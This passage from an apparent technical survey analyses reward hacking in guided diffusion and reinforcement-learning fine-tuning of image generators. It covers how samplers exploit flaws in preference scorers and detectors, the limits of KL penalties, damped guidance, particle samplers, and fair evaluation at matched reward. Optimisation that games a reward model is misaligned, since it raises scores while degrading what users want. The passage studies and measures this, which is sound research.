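| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 1.46 | 4.01 |

Mild guidance improves the images, and mean quality peaks at 5.43 when λ is about 1.2. Above a λ of about 1.9, the images are worse on average than unguided ones, and with very strong guidance the mean quality approaches 2. The mean reward rises throughout, because its rate of increase with λ equals the variance of the reward, which is never negative. Tracking the reward therefore doesn't reveal the decline in quality. A realism check doesn't either, because the diffusion model already produced all three kinds of image before guidance.

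### Realistic images that fool a classifier

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, searched for realistic images that a classifier gets wrong. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed image that the classifier mislabels even though the original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. The original label must remain the most probable because a change along the manifold can turn a handwritten 5 into a real 6, which the classifier would correctly label as a 6.

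They used small images of handwritten characters, clothes and faces. They also made a synthetic set by shifting, rotating and stretching letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew its manifold exactly. They attacked the classifiers by changing pixels in the usual way, then looked for the nearest point on the manifold to each attacked image. For the synthetic letters, this was almost always the original image. The attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold, so projecting it back would have undone the attack.

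Their second attack stayed on the manifold:

1. A network trained on images of one class encodes the image into a short code.
2. Gradient steps change the code to raise the classifier's loss, with each number in the code allowed to move by at most 0.3.
3. The decoder turns the changed code back into an image.

MPGD-Z searches in much the same way as the attack by Stutz and colleagues. Their attack found adversarial examples on all four datasets, though they report that these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. The faces were of limited quality, and where the networks only approximated the manifold, some examples were, strictly speaking, off it. The synthetic letters don't have this problem.

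Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on the kind of data the classifier is supposed to handle. Training on these examples made the classifiers more accurate on ordinary test images. If the same holds for reward models, better training data should reduce on-manifold hacking but not off-manifold hacking. DPAC's successful attacks on a ResNet-50 suggest that realistic adversarial images also exist for ImageNet classifiers.

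### What preference scorers and detectors select

Some errors of reward models are systematic, so guidance and reward training repeatedly exploit the same ones. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that training generators on human-preference scores often made their output collapse to recurring styles, colours and visual templates. Training on verifiable rewards, which a program can check, usually caused a more severe collapse, with missing or simplified backgrounds and repeated structures. GenEval, for example, scores the requested objects but not the scene around them. A realistic photograph of four apples on a blank background gets full marks, even if the user wanted a kitchen.

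Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro, which builds images token by token instead of denoising them. They trained it by reinforcement learning with four rewards: HPS (the preference scorer behind HPSv2), an object detector, a language model that judges whether an image fits its prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. Each reward mostly improved its own kind of score. Training on HPS produced vibrant, oversaturated images that contained the requested objects less reliably. Training on the detector or the language model produced simple scenes centred on the objects, with lower aesthetic scores.

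*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image generators, groups these results by type of reward. In its typology, aesthetic rewards lead to over-stylisation, such as oversaturated colours and extreme contrast, while rewards for matching the prompt lead to deformed objects. However, Hong and colleagues found deformation under every reward they tried, including HPS, with bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. The typology is still useful for describing failures, but the type of reward doesn't reliably predict which failure will appear.

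Neither type corresponds exactly to on-manifold or off-manifold hacking:

| Failure | Rewards that produced it | Could a real photograph look like this? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring style or template | Preference scores | Yes |
| Oversaturated colour | Preference scores | Yes, if mild |
| Empty or simplified background | Detectors and other checks | Yes |
| Deformed object | Every reward tested | No |

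A deformed racket is off the manifold even if every small patch of it looks like a photograph, so a projection that uses only local texture would probably miss it. Liu and colleagues also describe a method, ConsistentRFT, that divides errors in a way closer to what is needed here. It separates low-level errors, such as artefacts and deformations, from high-level ones, such as missing objects and wrong attributes, which can appear in a fully realistic image. The method reduced low-level errors by 49% and high-level errors by 38%.

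Hong and colleagues tested whether the reward models detect deformation. They collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made from a single prompt, with artefacts in one image and not the other. They then checked which image each reward model scored higher, counting a tie as half.

| Reward model | Prefers the clean image | Ties | Prefers the flawed image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
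| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would typically score within about 0.035 of 0.5, so HPS did no better than chance and the Aesthetic Score did somewhat worse. The detector's 143 ties are examples of what Wang and colleagues call equivalence classes. A reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score. Raising such a score therefore doesn't push the generator to keep the racket straight.

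### A KL penalty changes the speed

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that a KL penalty, the usual defence against reward hacking in fine-tuning, slowed the rise of the reward. But in its qualitative comparison, runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking at comparable rewards.

The tilting example suggests why this should happen. The tilted distribution is the exact solution of a penalised problem, as *Are we really tilting?* proves:

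$$\tilde p=\arg\max_q\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\tfrac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

A penalty with weight 1 therefore leads to the row for $\lambda=1$ in the table above, and a weight of 1/3 leads to the row for $\lambda=3$. An idealised run without a penalty passes through the same rows. If each update multiplies an image's probability by $\exp(\eta\times\text{reward})$, $n$ updates give the tilted distribution with $\lambda=n\eta$. Because the mean reward rises steadily with $\lambda$, two runs with the same mean reward have the same $\lambda$, and so the same share of vivid pictures. Real training follows this path only roughly, since a network can't change each image's probability separately.

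The penalty can do better only if it uses information that the reward lacks, as GARDO does with its extra scorers.

### Training on several rewards

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* addresses reward hacking by adding rewards with different flaws. The method fine-tunes a diffusion model with the help of a critic, a copy of the same model that learns to predict the finished image's reward from a partly denoised latent. When there are several rewards, they share one critic network, but each has its own small output head because rewards have different scales. With separate heads, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 0.499 on GenEval, 0.344 on HPSv2.1 and 0.290 on CLIP similarity, compared with 0.424, 0.314 and 0.280 with one shared head.

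The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The starting scores are low because all the runs left out classifier-free guidance.

| Training | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.201 |
| On that score alone | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.976 |
| On all three, equally weighted | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.924 |

Joint training kept 93% of the gain on GenEval, 73% on HPSv2.1 and 66% on CLIP. Training optimised these scores, so they show how much reward is lost by training jointly but not whether hacking fell. The evidence for less hacking is a set of example pictures. Training on GenEval alone gave the right objects without a background, and adding HPS kept the objects and brought back richer scenes.

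Adding a second reward only delays hacking to larger $\lambda$ unless the combined reward ranks the good images first. In the example with three kinds of image, a second reward for fitting the prompt gives 1 to the ordinary and well-composed images and, because it is imperfect, 0.5 to the vivid ones. At $\lambda=3$, tilting by the sum of the two rewards gives a mean quality of 5.75 instead of 4.01. But the vivid images still have the highest total, 2.5 against 2 for the well-composed ones, so at $\lambda=10$ they make up 94% of the output and quality falls to 2.34.

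Hong and colleagues found a similar limit. Training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier gains than either alone, but the pictures still looked oversaturated and deformed.

The trained critic can also guide sampling. Its gradient with respect to the noisy latent code points towards a higher predicted final reward, so the sampler needs neither the clean-image estimate nor the reward model. This raised HPSv2.1 more than generating several images and keeping the best one on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but less on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Combining the two methods worked best on both models. A critic that predicts HPSv2.1 accurately also predicts its bias towards vivid colour, so guiding with it should not reduce on-manifold hacking.

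### Guidance that overshoots the tilt

*Are we really tilting?* instead attributes reward hacking to the approximation that guidance uses to estimate the tilt. The paper defines reward hacking as any gain in reward that reduces fidelity to the learned distribution. By that definition, exact tilting is the benchmark and the overrated vivid images are not an error.

Exact guidance follows the gradient of $\log h_t(x)$, where

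$$h_t(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X_1)}\mid X_t=x\big]$$

is the average of the exponentiated reward over all finished images $X_1$ that could follow from the noisy image $x$. Here $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. Nobody can compute this average for real images, so practical methods replace it with a plug-in estimate, the average over $k$ sampled finished images, often with $k=1$.

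The effect is easiest to see when images are single numbers. Suppose unguided images follow a standard Gaussian and the reward is $r(x)=-(x-3)^2$, so the best image is 3. With $\lambda=1$, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| Method | Mean image | Standard deviation | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Exact tilt | 2 | 0.58 | −1.33 |
| Guidance with $k=1$ | 3.23 | 0.37 | −0.19 |

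Guidance with one sample overshoots the best image, and its outputs vary much less than they should. No choice of λ in the exact tilt would put the mean above 3. One-sample guidance gets a higher reward than the exact tilt only because its samples are further from what the diffusion model would produce. In this example, scoring the clean-image estimate, as DPS does, gives the same guidance on average, because the sampled image is the estimate plus noise that doesn't depend on $x$.

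The cause is that the plug-in estimate ignores the uncertainty about the finished image. Let that image have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ given the noisy one, and let $a$ be the best image. A standard Gaussian integral gives

$$\log h_t=-\frac{\lambda\,(m-a)^2}{1+2\lambda s^2}+\text{const.}$$

Plug-in guidance uses $-\lambda(m-a)^2$, so it pushes too hard by a factor of $1+2\lambda s^2$. Dividing λ by this factor at each step corrects the error, which is the paper's damped schedule:

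$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda s_t^2},\qquad s_t^2=\frac{\sigma^2(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2+t^2\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of unguided images. In the example, λ is damped to 0.33 at the start, 0.5 halfway through and 0.98 at $t=0.9$. The correction is exact for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and a reward of this form. For real images, the user tunes σ by hand.

Averaging over more samples is a much weaker correction. The paper proves that the outputs with $k$ samples differ from those with one sample by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$, so doubling the limit for 8 samples would take 4,096 samples. A smaller constant λ doesn't reproduce the tilt either.

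On FLUX.1-dev, undamped guidance produced several failed images that could pass for realistic. With a reward for brightness inside a circle, it removed a welder from the scene, while damped guidance kept him and still reached a high reward. With ImageReward, undamped guidance failed to produce the requested split into two scenes, while damped guidance produced it. These individual examples are only suggestive. Damping also weakens guidance overall, and the FLUX examples don't compare damped guidance with a weaker constant λ at the same reward.

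The schedule damps guidance least in the late steps. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that preference scorers should guide only the early steps, because the damping formula treats the reward as correct. Late guidance from a flawed reward model can add fine patterns that the denoiser has little time left to remove.

### Choosing between kinds of image

Plug-in guidance has a second problem, which damping doesn't fix. Suppose the unguided images form two well-separated groups of equal size, and the reward is 0 for one group and $-R$ for the other. With $\lambda R=3$, the exact tilt puts 95% of the images in the better group. Plug-in guidance leaves the split at 50%, because the reward's gradient is zero within each group. Generating $n$ images and keeping the one with the highest reward gives an image from the better group with probability $1-2^{-n}$, or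 94% with four images.

Best-of-$n$ sampling therefore corrects the choice between groups, and the paper recommends combining it with damping. But best-of-$n$ sampling also selects overrated images. With the three kinds of image above, the highest-reward image is vivid 10% of the time among 10 random images and 99% of the time among 500.

### A sampler that checks its own guidance

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, sample the tilted distribution with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many images at once and uses weights to correct for errors in the guidance. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* describes the procedure, here called DAS:

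1. Draw a set of noise images, called particles, and give each a weight of 1.
2. At each denoising step, move every particle with ordinary guidance, using the reward of its clean-image estimate.
3. Raise a particle's weight if its new position is more probable under the intended distribution for that step than under the guided sampler, and lower it otherwise.
4. When the weights become very uneven, copy particles with high weights and drop those with low ones.

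Weighted averages over the finished particles are guaranteed to converge to averages under the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows (*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, 2026). The intended distribution for each step scales the reward by a factor that rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the end. This tempering reduces the bias from inaccurate reward estimates at high noise levels (*Diffusion Tree Sampling*, 2025).

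Tempering and the damped schedule both weaken the reward early, but they correct errors differently. Damping changes the push itself, adds no compute and is exact only in the Gaussian case. DAS uses the push only as a proposal, so the weights can correct it for any reward. Because the weights also compare particles with one another, DAS can choose between groups of images if some particles start near the better group. DAS needs many images per output, and *Are we really tilting?* cites proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards, so the number of particles needed may sometimes be impractical.

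Kim and colleagues report that their method matches or exceeds fine-tuning methods on the target reward, while keeping diversity and generalising to other rewards. The generalisation is the most relevant result here, because a method that hacked its target reward would usually lower the others. It is still only indirect evidence against reward hacking, since reward models can share a bias.

### Which errors a better sampler can fix

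Guided images can go wrong because the sampler misses the tilted distribution or because the reward is wrong. Damping and DAS address the first problem. In the one-number example, they would move the mean from 3.23 to 2, the mean of the tilted distribution. If the user wanted 1 but the reward still targeted 3, the exact tilt would still put the mean at 2.

A better sampler can make the effect of a reward error worse. Suppose someone draws 100 unguided images from the three-kind example and weights them by $\exp(3\times\text{reward})$. There is a 37% chance that none of them is vivid, in which case the weighted images typically have a mean quality of about 7.0, compared with 4.01 under the exact tilt. With 10,000 images, some are almost certain to be vivid, and the mean quality is close to 4.01.

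On-manifold hacking can happen without low diversity, which Kim and colleagues list as a sign of over-optimisation. In the example, the output at $\lambda=3$ is spread more evenly over the three kinds of image than at $\lambda=0$, where 90% of the images are ordinary, but its quality is lower.

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes over-optimisation in fine-tuning to brittle reward gradients and a training objective that concentrates on a few modes. The example involves neither and still shows reward hacking, so removing both causes would not be enough to prevent it. Correcting the reward itself would prevent it, and with guidance this takes fairly little compute. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that fine-tuning needs compute-intensive retraining whenever the reward changes, while methods that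 act during sampling do not.

### Why realism constraints still help

Realism constraints still prevent the worst failures. Suppose the reward model also gives a score of 10 to a certain pattern of static, which has a true quality of 0. Following the gradient without a constraint would lead to that static. The diffusion model gives static a probability of practically zero, so a sampler that stays on the manifold can do no worse than the worst realistic images, here the vivid pictures with a quality of 2. Stutz and colleagues' finding that on-manifold adversarial examples are harder to find suggests that the constraint also slows hacking down. People's preference for MIRA's pictures over DNO's is further evidence that realism constraints help.

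Hong and colleagues provide a more detailed test with ArtifactReward, a realism check in the form of an extra reward. It asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of the answer "no". On the 202 pairs, its accuracy was 0.80. They added it to the training of the larger version of Janus-Pro, and GPT-4o rated the results:

| Training reward | Realism | Fit to the prompt | Aesthetics |
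|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.416 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.426 | 0.582 |

Training on HPS alone made the images more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Adding ArtifactReward more than reversed the loss of realism but only about half of the loss in prompt fit. Across all five training rewards tested on this model, ArtifactReward raised realism by 0.05 to 0.19 and prompt fit by at most 0.03. An image that doesn't match part of the prompt can still pass a realism check.

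*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* recommends another safeguard, stopping training early. In the three-kind example, that means stopping near $\lambda=1.2$. The user can't find that point from the reward or a realism measure, so they need a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings.

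## Measuring realism gained against reward lost

Comparing two remedies, like choosing when to stop guidance, requires a measure of quality other than the guiding reward, because that reward rises both when the image improves and when the sampler exploits a flaw in the reward model.

Measuring realism alone isn't enough either, because weaker guidance also makes images more realistic. A remedy is useful only if its images are more realistic than those of plain guidance at the same reward.

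### Why one guidance strength isn't enough

In the two-pixel example, the reward gradient is (1, 3) and real images lie on the horizontal axis. The table compares the raw gradient, the cone projection, and a sham remedy that only halves the gradient. Drift is the distance from the axis.

| Method | Gain at strength 1 | Drift at strength 1 | Drift at a gain of 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 3.16 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
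| Gradient halved | 1.58 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Cone projection | 2.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

At strength 1, the sham remedy looks best because it halves the drift, while the cone projection cuts it by 30%. At equal gain, the sham remedy does not reduce the drift, while the cone projection still cuts it by 19%.

A single strength can also flatter the less safe method. In the bird benchmark by Lee and Lee, at strength 0.5, the noise-predicting DiT had an accuracy of 29.6% and the clean-image model JiT-H had 23.6%, with almost the same Child FID (36.7 and 36.5). DiT looks clearly better in this comparison. The order reverses when the two models are compared at equal accuracy:

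| Accuracy | DiT: strength | DiT: Child FID | JiT-H: strength | JiT-H: Child FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 23.7% | 0.05 | 39.4 | 0.5 | 36.5 |
| About 26.6% | 0.1 | 38.1 | 3 | 32.9 |

JiT-H's lead grows from about 3 points to about 5 as accuracy rises, so one matched pair isn't enough either. Matching also becomes ambiguous once the reward stops rising. At strengths 3, 4, 6 and 10, JiT-H's accuracy is within 0.3 points of 26.6%, but its Child FID is 32.9, 31.6, 31.0 and 31.4. Lee and Lee used strength 3, which gives the smallest lead over DiT. Strength 6 would have given 7.1 points.

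### Training to the same aesthetic score

The closest thing to a comparison at a matched preference score comes from fine-tuning. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each of seven reinforcement learning methods until its Aesthetic Score rose from 5.51 to about 6.0, then compared the images on 12 other measures.

Their own method, SGPO, gives each stage of denoising a different reward. In the early steps, it rewards moving away from the starting noise. In the middle steps, it uses the Aesthetic Score, plus a bonus for varied changes that improve the fit to the prompt. In the late steps, it rewards staying close to what the original model would have produced, because by then the layout is settled and further optimisation mostly exaggerates details.

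| Method | Aesthetic (target) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | FID | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | – | – |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 49.4 | 0.868 |
| D3PO | 5.970 | 21.10 | 0.829 | 0.276 | 72.4 | 0.696 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 95.2 | 0.494 |
| B2DiffusionRL | 6.029 | 21.09 | 0.965 | 0.279 | 53.3 | 0.777 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 101.4 | 0.217 |

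F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The untrained model has no FID or F1 score, which suggests that its images served as the reference. If so, both columns measure distance from the original model's images, not from photographs.

SGPO came first or second on all 12 measures. The final scores match only loosely, ranging from 5.96 to 6.07, and SGPO's is the second lowest. TDPO's gain in the target score was 23% larger than SGPO's, so some of its extra damage may come from raising that score further. But D3PO finished only 0.003 above SGPO and did worse on every measure, so differences in final score can't explain SGPO's whole lead.

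An Aesthetic Score of 6 is also easy to reach. Zhai and colleagues got 6.11 by picking the best of 50 ordinary Stable Diffusion images, though with different prompts. Reward hacking is worse at higher scores, but Yan and colleagues compared the methods there only in charts. They report that SGPO largely resists hacking up to a score of 7 and then degrades slightly.

They matched the methods on the reward used in training, which can put a safer method at a disadvantage. Suppose only horizontal movement improves the image in the two-pixel example. A unit step along the raw gradient gains 3.16 in reward and moves 0.32 to the right. A method that stays on the horizontal axis has to move 3.16 to the right for the same reward, which is ten times as far. With real images, this could mean making the colours ten times as vivid. Matching on a separate judge's score, as Lee and Lee did with a second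 classifier, avoids the problem only if the judge doesn't share the guiding model's flaws.

### What each measure misses

Held-out reward models detect patterns that fool only the guiding model. Lee and Lee warn that a guiding classifier and a judging classifier with similar biases can miss the same artefacts. Held-out models can also disagree. In the table above, TDPO's PickScore stayed at its starting value while its ImageReward fell by a quarter, so a study that judged only by PickScore would have found no sign of hacking.

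For a single feature, FID is

$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation in each set of images. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in photographs. Guidance that narrows the images to one species might halve the standard deviation, and an artefact might shift the mean by 0.5. Both give an FID of 0.25, although only the artefact is damage. If half the generated images had a value of −1 and the other half +1, the FID would be 0, although the values are distributed quite differently from those of photographs. The ambiguity shows up in practice too. At 26.6% accuracy, JiT-H and DiT have almost the same FID against ImageNet (6.9 and 6.7), despite the gap in Child FID.

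CMMD compares CLIP features without reducing them to a mean and a covariance. Zhai and colleagues used 900 ordinary Stable Diffusion images as the reference, so both better composition and artefacts would raise it. The Aesthetic Score also uses CLIP features, so the two measures may miss the same flaws.

Precision doesn't penalise a generator for repeating one realistic image, and recall can stay high even when many of the other images are unrealistic. Reporting only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, doesn't show which of the two fell. For example, F1 is 0.72 when precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.6, and also when those values are swapped.

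Prompt agreement, usually measured by CLIP similarity, is even less sensitive to drift. CLIP similarity ranged only from 0.232 to 0.244 across the seven methods Yan and colleagues compared, while FID ranged from 49 to 101. CLIP scores do help compare MIRA, the noise optimiser by Zhai and colleagues, with methods that reach nearly the same Aesthetic Score. MIRA reached an Aesthetic Score of 5.65 and a CLIP score of 25.96, while DDPO fine-tuning reached 5.62 and 24.90. DyMO, another method that acts during sampling, reached 5.72 and 25.40 in about a sixth of MIRA's time.

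Diversity measures don't distinguish useful variety from noise, and a set of random static images can look very diverse.

*Temporal Alignment Guidance* measures realism without reference images. A small network predicts which denoising step a noisy image belongs to, and a large gap between the predicted and true steps suggests that the image has left the shell for that step. The method also follows the network's gradient to pull images back. In a test with deliberately corrupted sampling, this reduced the average gap from 104.1 to 41.8 at strength 1 and 39.0 at strength 2. FID fell from 193.6 to 120.9 at strength 1 but rose to 132.6 at strength 2. Once the sampler follows the network's gradient, the network is in effect another reward model, and its score can improve while the images get worse.

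Human preference is the closest measure of what users want, but studies are small and their results depend on the question. Zhai and colleagues limited theirs to 50 images to save the participants' time. Their automatic judge, GPT-4o, chose MIRA over DNO 80.0% of the time, and the participants did so 80.3% of the time. But they told GPT-4o to choose the image that maximises the target reward without compromising the fit to the prompt.

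### What the guidance papers measured

Lee and Lee surveyed 17 guidance papers published from 2022 to 2025. Only the SAG and PAG papers reported a manifold-aware measure, and both used precision and recall. These two methods steer through the diffusion network's attention layers and use no reward model. None of the surveyed papers on methods that follow a reward model's gradient reported such a measure, including the paper on MPGD (Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion).

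Eleven of the 17 papers reported FID, and the MPGD paper reported the related KID. Only the SAG and PAG papers used the recommended 50,000 images, and most of the others used between 1,000 and 2,048. FID represents each image with 2,048 numbers, so a covariance estimated from 1,000 images shows no variation in more than half of the directions.

Lee and Lee also say that no paper combined a sweep of guidance strengths with manifold-aware measures, but their own table lists both for the SAG and PAG papers. The claim holds for methods that use a reward model. Lee and Lee rate at least four papers as having a high risk of circular evaluation. FreeDoM, for example, used the same CLIP and face-segmentation networks to guide the images and to evaluate them.

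In the best-known shared benchmark, *TFG*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy and FID of DPS, MPGD and other methods on the same tasks. The benchmark covers 7 diffusion models, 16 tasks and 40 targets. They also proposed their own method, TFG, which has seven settings and includes the earlier methods as special cases. They report that it improves performance by 8.5% on average.

A thorough search over TFG's settings can't do worse than its special cases on the quantity the search maximises, so some of the 8.5% gain may come from better tuning. If that quantity is accuracy, the search will also favour settings whose images fool the classifier, which is Lee and Lee's main objection to the benchmark. They rate the benchmark's risk of circular evaluation as high. Its FIDs come from 2,048 images.

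The closest successor is Lee and Lee's bird benchmark, which uses Ye and colleagues' photographs and guiding classifier and adds a separate judge, Child FID and a sweep over guidance strengths. But Lee and Lee used it to compare diffusion models, guided by DPS, LGD and FreeDoM. Nobody seems to have tested the projection methods on it, and it has no preference scorers.

### A fairer test

A fair comparison of two remedies would go roughly as follows.

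1. Use the same diffusion model, prompts and starting noise for both, with the same computing time per image.
2. Sweep the guidance strength from zero until the images visibly break. Run plain guidance and best-of-$n$ sampling as baselines.
3. At each strength, record the guiding reward, the score of a judge trained on different data, and the distance to real images of the target.
4. Compare realism at equal judge scores, over the whole range that both methods reach.
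5. Show people pairs with equal judge scores, and then whole sets of images so that they can notice repetition.

Equal computing time matters when comparing methods because many repeat work within each step. Lee and Lee found that TFG multiplies the number of network evaluations by up to 16. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the Universal Guidance baseline re-noised the image and repeated the guidance at every step, while FreeDoM did so only at selected steps. Only three of the 17 surveyed papers fully matched compute.

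In one experiment, Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA as much time per image as each rival took. With the Aesthetic Score as the target, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to DAS, the particle sampler, for only 38% of prompts. It preferred MIRA to the best of 50 ordinary images for 53%, which is a tie because there were only 45 prompts. With brightness as the target, MIRA won 80% of the comparisons with DAS and 82% of those with best-of-50 sampling. MIRA used 9 GB of memory, DAS used 24 GB, and best-of-50 sampling used 2.6 GB. MIRA seems most useful when the target is something the diffusion model rarely produces, such as a very bright image for an ordinary prompt.

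### The remedies side by side

The table compares each remedy with the closest method that lacks it. "Not measured" marks a quantity missing from the experiment's reported results. Each comparison uses a different task, so figures in different rows aren't comparable. The last four rows cover fine-tuning methods, and the rest cover methods that act during sampling.

| Remedy | What it constrains | Realism gained | Reward lost | Added compute | Matched reward? |
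|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPGD-Z | Guided image, through an autoencoder | KID 0.0473 → 0.0445 | 7% of the gain | 19% more time | No |
| DPAC | One direction of the gradient | None clear (FID 35.4 → 34.6) | None | Negligible | Nearly |
| DiffRGD (against DSG) | Amount of noise | FID 110.0 → 80.7 | Little at the match, but a lower ceiling | 16.5 s per image, up from 4.5 s | Nearly |
| Clean-image prediction (JiT-H against DiT) | Diffusion network's output | Child FID 38.1 → 32.9 | None at the match, but a lower ceiling | Needs a different diffusion model | Yes |
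| MIRA (against DNO) | Drift of the output images | Not measured against photographs (CMMD 0.281 → 0.063) | 92% of the gain | None | No |
| White-noise projection | Noise and its gradient | Not measured against photographs | None (reward rose) | 0.04% of running time | No |
| Robust classifier | Reward model's response to small changes | FID 2.97 → 2.85 | Not measured | Adversarial training | No |
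| Robust CLIP (CLIP-JEM) | Reward model's response to small changes | Not measured | Not measured | Adversarial training | No |
| Random augmentations | Gradient, averaged over altered copies | Not measured directly (robust network's loss 6.17 → 5.98) | None | 6% more time per step | Nearly |
| RSA-FT | Sharpness of the reward | Not measured against photographs | None (reward rose) | About twice the training | No |
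| Adv-GRPO | Reward model, by retraining it | Experts preferred its images 70% of the time | 4% of the gain | Retraining part of the reward model | Nearly |
| GARDO | Images on which scorers disagree | Not measured (HPSv3 8.11 → 9.75) | 3% of the gain | Two extra scorers | Nearly |
| SGPO (against DDPO) | Late denoising steps | Not measured against photographs (FID from the original model 95.2 → 49.4) | None at the match | None (6.6 hours of training to reach a set PickScore, down from 10.4) | Nearly |

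Only the rows for DPAC, DiffRGD and clean-image prediction compare generated images with real ones at a matched or nearly matched reward. DPAC shows no clear gain in realism. DiffRGD's FIDs come from only 100 images each. The diffusion models in the clean-image comparison differ in more than their prediction target, but only that row matches the reward on a network that wasn't used for guidance or training.

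A proper test would be most useful for robust CLIP, because there are no figures for its realism or its reward. The test could use CLIP-JEM and ordinary CLIP to guide the same diffusion model over a range of strengths, with a vision-language model judging whether each image fits its prompt. Both reward models already exist, so the experiment would need no training.
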